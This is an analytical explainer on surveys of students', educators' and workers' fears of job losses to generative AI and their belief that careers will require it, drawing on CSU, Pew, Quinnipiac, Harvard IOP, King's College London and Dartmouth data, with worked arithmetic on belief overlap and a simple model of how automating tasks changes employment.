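# Students' and educators' fears of losing jobs to generative AI, and the belief that they must use it to compete

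## Two beliefs: that AI threatens jobs and that careers will require it

Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces text, code or images on request. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many students, teachers and workers have come to expect that people will lose jobs to such software. Many also believe they will have to use it to find or keep work. Surveys tend to report the two beliefs together, as percentages.

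The largest such survey in higher education comes from California State University (CSU), a public system of 22 campuses. In fall 2025 researchers at San Diego State University, one of those campuses, put a questionnaire to the system's students, faculty and staff. They received 94,060 responses: 80,626 from students, 6,085 from faculty and 7,349 from staff. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) reports these shares of agreement:

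| Statement, in brief | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI's impact on job security | 82% | 78% | 74% |
| AI will become an essential part of most professions | 69% | 78% | 82% |
| AI will matter in one's own career | 58% | 69% | 72% |

Students worry most about job security and are the least convinced that AI will be essential. Staff, who work in areas such as finance, information technology and food service, show the opposite pattern.

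### What respondents agreed to

CSU East Bay's *CSU AI Survey*, a page from one of the campuses, lists all 34 statements. The one on jobs reads, "I have concerns about AI's impact on job security." It doesn't specify whose jobs, so a student could agree while thinking of her own first job, her father's job or the economy at large.

Faculty and staff probably faced the same ambiguity. The San Diego Community College District used San Diego State's questionnaire a year earlier, and SDCCD's *Artificial Intelligence Survey Briefing* (2025) shows the same sentence in the student and employee versions. A professor who agreed may have been thinking of her own job or her students' prospects. Press coverage has left out this ambiguity. Local News Matters' *Cal State students widely embrace AI tools but mistrust results* (2026) reported that 82% of students worry about "their future job security".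 Other questionnaires are clearer about whose jobs are in question. Cal State LA's *Faculty AI Survey* (2024) asked professors about "students' employment prospects and job security".

The 58% figure is also based on a weaker statement than it appears to be. California State University introduces the figure with the phrase "When asked about their own careers", directly after the shares who think AI will be essential, so a reader could easily conclude that 58% of students consider AI essential to their own careers. The statement students saw was "AI will play a significant role in my future career." An illustrator who expects AI to take half her commissions could agree with that. She could also agree that AI will be essential to most professions while expecting those professions to employ fewer people. Neither statement is about whether the respondent needs to learn AI.

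Respondents chose from six answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, so anyone without an opinion had to lean one way. (Cal State LA's form had a neutral midpoint.) The headline figures count "somewhat agree" as agreement, and that answer makes up a much larger share of the agreement that careers will require AI than of the concern about job security. CSU East Bay posted its own undated results in full, evidently from the student version of the form. There, 81.9% had concerns about job security, almost exactly the systemwide share, and 36.9% strongly agreed. On AI becoming essential to most professions, 73% agreed, but only 14.9% strongly and 34.3% somewhat. Most of these students held both beliefs, but they agreed more strongly about job security.

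### Displacement, augmentation and exposure

"Job security" also covers effects that labour economists distinguish. Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings that would have existed, because AI does the work. Lost openings matter most to students, who usually have no job to lose. A firm that stops hiring graduates because AI does the work has displaced them, even if it dismisses nobody. Augmentation is the use of AI to help workers do their jobs without replacing them.

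The same AI program can augment people's work or automate it, depending on how they use it. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at a selective US college and found that they mostly used AI to augment their learning, for example by asking for explanations or feedback. They also used it to automate tasks, such as producing an essay. At work, employers often decide how AI is used, which is one reason people in the same field can expect different things from it.

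SDCCD sorted the community college students' open answers about their careers into groups. Students heading for physical work such as nursing did not expect AI to replace them. Others thought it would take over the mundane parts of their jobs, and others feared that it would replace their labour completely. *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey*, by the university technology association EDUCAUSE, lists job transformation and job replacement as separate risks. The CSU statement does not distinguish the two, so its 82% may include both students who expect their work to change and students who expect it to disappear.

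Labour-market research also relies on a measure called AI exposure, which scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers typically break the occupation into tasks, judge which of them AI could help with, and combine the judgements into one number. The score is not a forecast of job loss. Employment can rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same score, because employers may use the saved time to take on more work or to cut staff.

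### What "competitive" can mean

People who say they must use AI to stay competitive may have different rivals in mind, one of which is AI itself. An employee of the San Diego college district predicted that AI "will remove teachers altogether". If that happens, knowing how to prompt ChatGPT would help teachers little.

More often, the feared competitor is another person who uses AI. A computer science major who did not want to use the technology at all told the CSU researchers, in a comment that Local News Matters printed, that "if I don't, then I'll be left behind". For this student, learning AI is a defence. It gives an advantage only while some competitors lack the skill, and once everyone has it, it only keeps the student from falling behind.

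The third worry is about the value of the degree, which employers treat as evidence of what a graduate can do. AI can weaken that evidence. About 80% of CSU's student respondents were not comfortable submitting AI-generated work as their own, which leaves roughly one in five who were. Katie Karroum of the Cal State Student Association told Local News Matters that some professors teach AI and others forbid it, so some students graduate with AI literacy and some without. Employers would see the same diploma in both cases. A student can have this worry without fearing that AI will take the job or that a classmate will use it better.

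CSU's questionnaire contains no statement about competing for work in any of these senses. The nearest, "Students who use AI for their coursework have an advantage academically", concerns grades, and 52.1% agreed with it at CSU East Bay. By contrast, Cal State LA asked its faculty directly whether students with AI skills would be "more competitive" after graduating. The CSU figures therefore show how many people expect AI to matter at work, but they provide little evidence about perceived competitiveness, meaning a person's belief about how well they can compete for jobs.

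### How many people hold both beliefs

The published totals do set limits on the overlap. Take 100 students who match them: 82 have concerns about job security and 69 think AI will become essential to most professions. Only 18 students are unconcerned, so even if all 18 are among the 69, the other 51 must come from the concerned group. The smallest possible overlap is therefore 82 + 69 − 100 = 51%. The largest is 69%, which would require every student who thinks AI will be essential to be worried too. The same arithmetic for faculty and staff gives:

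| Share holding both beliefs | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 51% | 56% | 56% |
| Expected if the beliefs were unrelated | 57% | 61% | 61% |
| Largest possible | 69% | 78% | 74% |

These limits assume that the same people answered both questions, which is nearly true. At CSU East Bay, 2,295 people responded to the statement on job security and 2,240 to the one on professions. Rounding in the published percentages could move the limits by about one percentage point.

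So at least half of the students who responded, around 41,000 people, agreed with both statements. That fits what E. J. Sobo, an anthropologist at San Diego State who helped develop the survey, told KPBS's *Survey finds widespread use, mixed feelings about AI* (2026): feelings about AI are "not just an either-or". However, this minimum depends on including people who only somewhat agreed. At East Bay, 60.9% chose "agree" or "strongly agree" on job security and 38.7% on AI becoming essential. Those shares add up to 99.6%, so it is arithmetically possible that nobody there chose either answer for both statements. Using the statement about one's own career instead lowers the minimum for students systemwide from 51% to 40%.

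The totals also do not show whether students who hold one belief are more likely to hold the other. Among the 100 students, the totals in the press release would be the same whether 51, 57 or 69 hold both beliefs. If 51 do, every unconcerned student thinks AI will be essential, compared with 62% of the concerned ones. If 69 do, 84% of the concerned students think so and none of the unconcerned ones do. If 57 do, the share is about the same in both groups.

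In the community college district, the groups of students who worried more about job security tended to be less convinced that AI would become essential. On the six-point scale, students aged 18 to 24 averaged 4.45 on concern about job security and 3.76 on AI becoming essential, while those aged 30 to 39 averaged 4.14 and 4.31. Students who gave their gender as something other than male or female were the most worried of the gender groups, at 5.33, and the least convinced, at 3.05. These averages are weak evidence about individuals, since the most worried students within each group could still be the most convinced.

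A cross-tabulation would settle whether the same students hold both beliefs, by counting those who agreed with both statements, only one, or neither. The researchers could produce it from their file of individual answers, and the full six-point answers would show whether strong worry goes with strong conviction that careers will require AI. Breaking the table down by field of study would help rule out the possibility that computing students, for example, simply score high on everything. The public dashboard built by Goldberg, a San Diego State professor, has filters for educational status and background, which let readers compare groups of students but not worried students with unworried ones. To find out whether worry leads people to conclude that they need AI, researchers would have to question the same people more than once, but CSU's survey is anonymous and cannot link one year's answers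 to the next.

### Who answered

California State University (CSU) invited everyone to take its survey and counted whoever replied, so its respondents are an opt-in sample, despite their large number. People who choose to take part may differ from those who don't, and CSU cautions that the results "may not be representative of the full CSU population". In a probability sample, by contrast, researchers draw people at random from a population, so each member has a known chance of selection and the results apply to the whole population within a calculable margin of error.

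According to the university's announcement, reprinted in Price (2026), *New Report From California State University (CSU)*, more than 470,000 students and 61,000 faculty and staff were invited to take the survey. About 17% of the students and 22% of the employees responded. In a random sample of 80,626, the margin of error on the 82% figure would be about 0.3 percentage points. That margin does not apply here, because the main source of error is the 83% of students who did not respond.

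The claim that most CSU students worry about job security is better supported than the claim that most expect professions to need AI. Concern about job security would be a minority view among all invited students only if fewer than about 43% of non-respondents shared it, compared with 82% of respondents. A gap that wide seems unlikely. For the belief that AI will become essential, the threshold is about 46%, compared with 69% of respondents, and a gap of 23 points is easier to imagine.

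It is hard to guess which way the sample leans. The organisers tried to reach people with no strong interest in the subject. Chico State's *CSU AI Survey & Gift Card Giveaway* (2025) offered faculty and staff a chance to win an iPad, and Chico State's *Week 5* invited students to fill in a form that would take under ten minutes, "whether you use AI or not". But the sponsor was also a large customer of ChatGPT, with a contract it has since renewed at $13 million a year, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). Some critics of the contract may have answered in order to object, and others may have ignored the invitation.

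The campuses also contributed unevenly. San Diego State University's *AI Survey* page reports that 16,396 people there responded in fall 2025, a response rate of 38%. If all of them are in the systemwide file, San Diego State accounted for about 17% of the respondents but roughly 8% of the people invited. Unless the analysts corrected for this, the systemwide totals overrepresent a campus that requires first-year students to earn a micro-credential in AI use.

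CSU ran the survey again from September 21 to October 19, 2026. San Diego State University's *AI Survey* page provides publicity messages for campuses to send out for that round, including one that tells potential respondents that employers increasingly demand AI literacy from new hires. Students who read that message shortly before the questionnaire may be more likely to agree that AI will become essential to most professions. The message could therefore account for part of any rise in agreement between 2025 and 2026.

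## The view that AI will remove the jobs students are training for

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs by about 2030. According to King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), he has since suggested that jobs will adapt. Many students still believe something close to his original forecast. In Gecker and Sanders's Associated Press article *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (2026), Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old at Miami University in Ohio, says, "Everyone has a fear that entry-level jobs will be taken by AI." She had been majoring in business analytics, and software could now do much of the basic statistics and coding she was learning.

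### Why beginners would lose out first

Managers usually have to explain a beginner's work, including which records to look at, what format to use and what a correct answer looks like. Someone senior then checks the result. A trainee accountant matches invoices to payments, for example, and a junior programmer writes tests for code that a colleague designed. This kind of work suits generative AI because instructions written for a trainee will serve as a prompt with few changes, and if the result is easy to check, a mistake wastes a few minutes. Senior work is harder to hand over because much of what an experienced person knows, such as which client will object to what, was never written down.

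In the first years after ChatGPT came out, AI could write a paragraph or a short piece of code, but somebody, often a beginner, had to split the job into pieces and fit the results together. This was a good reason to doubt that AI would remove the jobs students were training for. It is a much weaker reason in software now that AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Senior programmers give new colleagues assignments of about that size. The view that AI will remove jobs is less convincing in fields where checking the work is slow. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but testing a marketing plan takes much longer.

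The argument also depends on how firms cut jobs. Dismissing staff costs money and attracts attention, while leaving a post empty costs little and the firm doesn't have to announce it. Suppose 100 people leave a firm of 1,000 each year and 100 graduates replace them. If the firm stops hiring for a year, it shrinks by 10% without dismissing anyone, but that year's graduates lose all 100 openings. A small fall in total employment can therefore mean a very large fall in openings for people starting out.

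Job seekers can't tell from their own experience whether AI removed the openings they hoped for. Ben Aybar, who graduated in computer science from the University of Chicago, told Gecker and Sanders that he applied for about 50 jobs, mostly in software engineering, and didn't get one interview. AI may have removed some of those jobs, but hundreds of people may also have applied for each one, or software firms may have been cutting back for other reasons. Payroll records of young workers, which a later section covers, are therefore better evidence than personal experience.

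One objection is that firms will need experienced people in ten years, and experienced people start as beginners. But a firm that trains beginners may lose them to a rival as soon as they become useful. Each firm can gain by leaving the training to others, even if this leaves them all short of senior staff. This reply also weakens the case for blaming AI, because firms can be reluctant to train for unrelated reasons. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) mentions remote work and a declining willingness to train inexperienced staff as possible causes of weak hiring among young white-collar workers.

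The other main objection is that firms may spend what they save on new projects and hire people to work on them. When King's College London asked what companies would do with the savings, 51% of British employers said companies would invest in more AI and 38% said they would hire people for new roles. Only 18% of workers expected such hiring. Both groups were guessing about companies in general, so the survey doesn't show what any firm has done.

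### How the expectation has spread since 2023

An earlier survey found students more optimistic. In autumn 2023 Siraj, Duke and Plötz (2025), in *The GenAI Generation*, surveyed students at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Between 63% and 81%, depending on the group, thought generative AI would be good for their careers, although concern about the technology was already high. Only 115 of the 5,655 undergraduates invited answered, and these students, who attended a technical university and knew the technology well, are hardly typical.

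The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of all adults who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. Among adults under 30, it kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

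Pew also asked directly about jobs. From June 22 to 28, 2026, it surveyed 3,488 US adults from a panel that it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, which makes this a probability sample. The question was whether AI would lead to more jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, fewer jobs, or not much difference. The shares expecting fewer were:

| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
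|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |
| All adults | 64% | 71% | +7 |

Young adults are no more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than people aged 30 to 64, though they were more hopeful two years ago. Among all adults, the rise in pessimism came, on balance, from people who had expected little difference or had been unsure. The share who thought AI would make little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who were unsure fell from 16% to 14%, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%.

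Pew's figures support the claim that most young Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, but they don't show that most expect to be shut out of work themselves. A student who graduates next summer could expect fewer jobs in 2046 and still feel fairly relaxed about finding a first job.

Two other polls found growing concern about AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Outside the United States, *AI jumps to second-biggest concern for undergraduates around the world* (Kitson, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey by the Global Undergraduate Awards in which 55% of undergraduates named AI as a concern, up from 48% a year before. The chair of the awards attributes this to the job market, but that is his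 interpretation, since the students were choosing from a list of world issues. The published account gives no sample size.

### Whose job the question is about

A Quinnipiac University poll provides the best test of how wording affects answers because it asked the same people about jobs in general and about their own. Interviewers surveyed 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 2026, by calling randomly generated phone numbers. Seventy percent thought AI was likely to decrease "the number of job opportunities for people". But of the 800 respondents who had a job, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make that job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

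The gap is widest for the youngest adults, those born between 1997 and 2008. Of these, 81% expected fewer opportunities, and 26% of those in work were worried about their own job. Complacency is one possible explanation, but there is a better one. The question about obsolescence concerns the job a person has now, and many people in their early twenties have jobs they don't intend to keep. A student who waits tables may be quite sure that AI won't take the restaurant job and quite unsure that an analyst's job will exist after graduation. A poll that asks only about current jobs will miss the fear that students talk about most. (The youngest group is also small, so its figures are less precise than the 4-point margin of error for all employed respondents.)

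The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) asked 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 how much of a threat AI was "to your job prospects". Of those surveyed, between November 3 and 7, 2025, 26% called it a major threat, 33% a minor threat and 23% no threat, while 16% didn't know. The institute's summary, *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), combines the major and minor answers and reports that 59% see AI as a threat, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. The combined figure doesn't show that more than half of the 59% considered the threat minor.

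The same respondents were less pessimistic when the question allowed for gains. 44% expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created for them, 14% expected the reverse, and the rest expected no change or weren't sure. College students were about as likely to expect losses (45%) as young people who were neither in college nor held a degree (42%), and somewhat more likely to expect gains (16% against 11%). If AI mainly threatens office work for beginners, college students should be far more worried than the other group. Either the fear doesn't follow the argument about beginners' tasks very closely, or young people without degrees have their own reasons for it.

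Some of the pessimism isn't about AI. In spring 2026, Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked students at four-year colleges how hard it would be for their classmates to find a permanent job "based on the current state of the economy". Of the 342 students, 70% said it would be difficult. The question didn't mention AI. Students who already expect a bad job market may well agree that AI threatens their prospects when a pollster suggests it, and a single poll can't separate that general pessimism from fear of AI.

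*AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) is from Jobs for the Future, a US nonprofit that works on training and employment. Its contractor surveyed 3,020 people aged 16 and over between November 28 and December 8, 2025. The contractor included extra people from some groups, such as those without a four-year degree, and then weighted the results to match the population. When asked how AI had affected their own ability to get a job, 46% of respondents said it had made no difference, 28% said it had made it easier and 26% said it had made it harder.

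Newcomers were the exception in Jobs for the Future's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026), where 39% of workers with less than a year's experience said AI had made it harder to get a job. This fits the argument about beginners but is weak support for it, because people in their first year of work have looked for a job recently and rejected applicants rarely learn why. Among everyone with up to three years' experience, the share was 27%, barely above the 25% for more experienced workers.

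The organisation also asked whether AI was doing more good or more harm to people's job chances, wealth and quality of life. In 2024, 45% of respondents saw more good and 41% saw more harm. By late 2025, 38% saw more good and 44% saw more harm. Because the question combines jobs with wealth and quality of life, the results don't show how much of the change concerns work.

Put side by side, the American results for young or inexperienced people look like this:

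| What people agreed to | Who | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities for people | Adults born 1997–2008 | 81% | Quinnipiac University |
| AI will mean fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | Ages 18–29 | 73% | McClain and Park |
| AI is a major or minor threat to my job prospects | Ages 18–29 | 59% | Harvard IOP |
| AI will take more opportunities from me than it creates | Ages 18–29 | 44% | Harvard IOP |
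| AI has made it harder for me to get a job | Workers with under a year's experience | 39% | Jobs for the Future |
| AI is a major threat to my job prospects | Ages 18–29 | 26% | Harvard IOP |
| I'm concerned AI may make my job obsolete | Employed adults born 1997–2008 | 26% | Quinnipiac University |

The polls differ in date and method, so small differences between rows mean little, but those factors can't explain a range as wide as 26% to 81%. California State University's figure of 82% for concern about "job security" is at the high end, as one would expect for a statement that doesn't refer to any particular person's job.

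### Polls to weigh less

Some companies that publish polls about AI and jobs also sell recruitment, job advertising or AI training. They choose the questions and which answers to publicise, and they benefit when workers are worried. Randstad, one of the world's largest recruitment agencies, surveyed 27,000 workers across 35 markets, but a large sample doesn't remove that problem. The Star reported the main finding under the headline *Young workers most worried about AI affecting jobs, Randstad survey shows* (2026). Quinnipiac's poll found the same age pattern in views on job opportunities, but Pew's did not.

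In a survey by Resume Now, a career-services company, 60% of US workers expected AI to cut more jobs than it added in 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *Long-term Fears Build* (2026). The job site Indeed surveyed over 2,000 workers and found that a smaller share, a little over a third, feared AI would hurt their job prospects and career growth, according to *American Workers Fear Artificial Intelligence More Than Burnout*, an article from NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants. The lowest figure comes from Workera, which sells AI-skills services. EMARKETER's *Workers are prepping for AI-led shifts before seeing real-time role changes* reports that only 10% of workers in Workera's survey expected AI to cost them their job, while 76% planned to learn new AI skills. Workera has more to gain from the 76% figure than from the 10%. Commercial interests therefore don't always lead to higher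 reported fear, but they are a reason to rely on other polls where they exist.

In an August 2026 poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 for Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The percentage could be this high even if AI had replaced few workers, because each respondent knows many people. If one worker in 500 had lost a job to AI, the losses were spread evenly, and each respondent knew 150 workers, about 26% of respondents would know at least one person it had happened to (1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26). Respondents may also be wrong about the cause, since few people see why an employer let a friend go. Axios adds that research suggests a smaller share of job losses from AI.

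### Britain, and what employers expect

The largest recent study outside the United States to question students and employers together comes from the Policy Institute at King's College London. The polling company Opinium carried it out in April 2026, with 2,000 members of the British public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees. People chose which of two statements came closer to their view. King's College London reports the results:

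| Group | AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, causing widespread unemployment | AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 57% | 17% |
| Ages 16–29 | 56% | 22% |
| University students | 55% | 33% |
| Employers | 37% | 49% |

British students are thus about twice as likely as the public to expect enough new jobs. They are also the group most inclined to believe Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which 63% of them thought likely, compared with 56% of the public. The two views are compatible, since AI could create jobs for experienced people while removing entry-level ones. Half of the students also thought it likely that AI would eliminate about 90 million jobs worldwide and create nearly double that number. At least 13% of the students must have considered both forecasts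 likely, since the two shares add up to 113%.

Fear of losing one's own job to AI varies widely between countries. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), about half of internet users in China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs, as did about two-thirds in South Korea and India. Two years earlier, Ipsos (2024) found that 36% of people across 32 countries expected AI to replace their job in the coming years. The difference isn't good evidence of a rise, because the sets of countries differ and people agree much more easily that AI might replace their jobs than that it will. The looser wording probably also helps explain why S&P Global's figure for Americans is so far above Quinnipiac's 30%.

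Employers have the most direct say in whether entry-level jobs survive. In the British study, 59% of them thought it likely that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. But only 23% expected AI to be mainly replacing workers in their own organisation by then, and 49% expected it to be mainly assisting them. Perhaps employers, like workers, expect the job losses to happen somewhere else. The answers may also be consistent, since an employer whose AI helps 90 experienced employees and does work once done by ten trainees could truthfully say that it is mainly assisting workers.

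The British careers body Prospects asked about graduate jobs specifically. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) describes a "discrepancy" between the fears of 710 people early in their careers and the plans of 30 employers. With only 30 employers, the margin of error on a share near half would be about 18 percentage points even in a random sample. Prospects also asked employers about deliberate replacement, whereas the argument about beginners requires only that firms hire fewer of them. An employer with no plan to replace its graduate roles could still hire four graduates next year where it used to hire five.

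## The view that AI will change jobs rather than remove them

Many people expect AI to affect jobs more by changing them than by removing them. They think it will take over parts of most jobs while people go on doing the rest, perhaps with more colleagues than before. The two effects can happen together, since an employer that hires four graduates instead of five probably also changes what those four do.

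### A job as a bundle of tasks

A junior market researcher writes questionnaires, cleans data, draws charts, drafts reports and meets with clients, who may change their minds about what they want to know. Generative AI can do some of these tasks well, but the firm may still need the researcher because the tasks depend on each other. The person presenting the findings has to know why the questionnaire left out a question, and the client wants someone to call when a number looks wrong. Software that does part of the work frees some of the researcher's time.

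How those hours are used depends on customer demand. If research becomes cheaper, some clients will order more of it, and businesses that never bought any may start. The extra orders can take up as many hours as were freed, or more.

In discussing why students haven't abandoned degrees with high AI exposure, the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, similarly suggests that the mix of tasks in exposed occupations may be changing in ways that leave plenty of work for new graduates. Exposure scores aren't enough to determine whether this is happening, because they don't account for how customers respond to lower prices.

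In a May 2026 poll for the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that over half of workers thought AI would eventually do at least some parts of their job as well as they could, but only a quarter thought it could replace 25% or more of their responsibilities.

### What happens when AI does four tasks out of ten

Suppose a market-research report takes ten hours of work, one hour on each of ten tasks, and labour is the only cost. At $50 an hour, the report sells for $500. AI then does four of the tasks at no cost. The report now takes six hours. If competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, it sells for $300, or 60% of the old price.

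Economists measure how strongly customers respond to a price with the price elasticity of demand, called e here. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%. If e stays constant as the price falls, sales grow by a factor of 0.6^(−e). Employment is the number of hours per report multiplied by the number of reports, so relative to its old level it becomes:

0.6 × 0.6^(−e) = 0.6^(1 − e)

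For an occupation that starts with 100 workers producing 100 reports, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Reports sold | Workers needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 | about 22% lower |
| 1 | 167 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 215 | 129 | about 29% higher |

The turning point is e = 1 because customers then spend the same total on reports as before, and all of that money pays for labour. Below 1, they buy more reports but spend less overall. A company needs one set of audited accounts a year however little the audit costs, so demand for audits probably responds weakly to price. Demand for custom software may respond strongly, since many small businesses want it but can't afford it.

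The example's assumptions favor the optimists. If firms keep the $200 saving as profit, the price and sales stay the same and 40 of the 100 jobs are lost. AI also costs money, and somebody has to check its output. If these expenses add $50 to each report without adding work in the occupation, the price falls only to $350. Employment then drops by about 14% at e = 1, and keeping all the jobs requires an elasticity of about 1.4.

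A single firm's experience can also mislead. A firm that uses AI to cut its prices before its rivals do takes some of their customers, so its sales may rise steeply even if clients as a whole buy little more. Its managers could truthfully report that AI had led them to hire, even while total employment in the occupation fell.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI stops at four tasks. If it does eight, employment falls by 55% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than doubles at 1.5. If it does all ten, employment is zero at any elasticity. The optimistic case therefore depends on people continuing to do some part of the job better or more cheaply than software. That is harder to count on in programming, where AI agents already complete whole assignments, than in nursing.

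An occupation can shrink without reducing the total number of jobs. At e = 0.5, clients spend about 22% less on reports and can spend the difference on other things, which creates work for other people. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment, but someone who has just finished a degree in market research will find little comfort in it.

Most firms expect much smaller effects than those in the example. *Workers, bosses, disagree on whether AI will create jobs* (2026), a news item, describes a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. More than 80% of the executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the past three years. The executives forecast a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, whereas doing a ten-hour job in six hours is a gain of 67%.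 For a 1.4% gain and the elasticities in the table, the formula gives a rise or fall in employment of less than 1%.

The executives expected AI to lead to job cuts, and the workers expected it to raise employment. In the example's terms, they disagree about whether e is above or below 1. Executives know more than workers about their firms' hiring plans, but they may be no better at guessing how customers will respond.

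### How beginners can lose while the total grows

The formula treats all workers as interchangeable, but firms don't. Suppose an occupation has 40 beginners, who do four of its ten tasks, such as cleaning data and drawing charts, and 60 experienced workers, who do the other six. AI then takes over three of the beginners' tasks and one of the experienced workers' tasks.

In the hopeful case, where e = 1.5, sales rise to 215 reports, so each task that people still do needs about 21.5 workers instead of 10. Beginners have one task left, which employs about 22 of them, and experienced staff have five, which employ about 108. Total employment grows by 29%, but jobs for beginners fall by nearly half.

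Firms in this position would be short of experienced people and would have a reason to train some. Beginners might then start on work they used to reach in their third year, with AI doing the routine part. But each firm would still gain by leaving the training to other firms. So even if AI changes an occupation rather than removing it, it may still remove the entry-level jobs.

SurveyMonkey found that two-thirds of students, and more than half of workers, thought entry-level workers were the most at risk of losing opportunities to AI. The labour-market evidence is mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that declines in young workers' employment were concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate work, while Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026.

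### What Dartmouth students said

Between June and September 2026, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College, a highly selective US institution, along with 332 students about to start there and 1,003 students at four-year colleges across the United States. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, they report that 84% of the Dartmouth respondents said AI was changing the nature of jobs in the field they hoped to enter rather than eliminating jobs.

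The evidence doesn't show that American students in general hold this view. Dartmouth (2026), in its summary of the survey, gives national figures beside many of its own students' answers, but gives the jobs result for Dartmouth alone. A national figure of 84% in the summary is the share of students who think using AI for writing can hurt the development of writing skills.

In both groups, 70% said AI use had made take-home work unfair. But 74% at Dartmouth said strong AI skills would be important for their careers, compared with 55% nationally, so the national figure on jobs could also be quite different from 84%. I would guess it is lower, since students at less selective colleges can't rely as much on their college's name when openings are scarce.

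The Dartmouth undergraduates who replied, in return for a $20 gift card, were about a quarter of the student body. International students were overrepresented, at 26% of respondents compared with 13% of all undergraduates, and some of them may have had other countries' job markets in mind.

The wording matters more, because a field can change and shrink at once. In the market research example, when e is 0.5, every remaining job is different and about 22% of the jobs have gone. A student who expected that might well choose "changing". Dartmouth's summary describes the finding more cautiously than the paper does, as changing jobs "but not necessarily eliminating them". Both versions are in the present tense, so a student could agree with either and still expect job losses later.

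Dartmouth is also asking employers that often hire its students whether entry-level jobs are growing in number, shrinking or changing in the skills they need. The answers will be more useful if employers can say that there are fewer jobs and that the jobs are changing.

### Pressure to keep up with classmates

Nationally, 39% of students said they felt they had to use AI because their peers did. The figure was 40% at Dartmouth but 14% among its incoming students, who answered before they arrived and were asked about high school. This suggests that students feel the pressure mostly in college. The pressure concerns coursework, however, and a student who feels it may have no view about competing for a job.

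Some of the pressure may come from a mistaken idea of what classmates do. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives these results for the national sample:

| Use of AI | Do it themselves | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing | 8% | 50% |
| Getting problem-set answers without trying to understand them | 11% | 49% |
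| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think some students are hiding their own cheating and others are overestimating everyone else's. They also consider whether students report the worst behaviour they have seen. That is plausible for pasting in AI text. If 8% of students do it, someone who knows how eight classmates work has about an even chance of knowing at least one who does (1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.49). For summarising readings, the same calculation gives 98%, far above the 60% who said their peers did it. The gap between what students report about themselves and about their peers also disappears for explaining concepts, which students don't mind admitting to.

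### One's own field and other people's

The Dartmouth result seems to conflict with the fear found in other surveys. Fortune (2026) mentions an April survey in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Part of the reason for the difference is that the Dartmouth question was about the student's own field, and people often think other fields are in more danger.

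Xie, Li and Cheng (2025), in *Between Regulation and Accessibility*, found that some students saw AI as a greater threat to other fields than to their own. They interviewed 15 undergraduates at a prestigious Chinese university in July and August 2024, six in science or technical subjects and nine in social sciences or humanities. Yuheng, a humanities student, thought programmers might face unemployment, while AI "cannot replace humanistic care". Luyi, from the science and technical group, thought AI was "likely to replace many liberal arts students" and that science and technology majors had little to worry about for now.

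They can't both be right about which group is in more danger. Light compared course descriptions with patent texts to measure how much of what students learn AI can do, and found the highest exposure in fields heavy in writing and data analysis. Those fields cover much of what both groups study. Luyi's reason, that ChatGPT wasn't advanced enough to threaten technical jobs, has also become much weaker since 2024.

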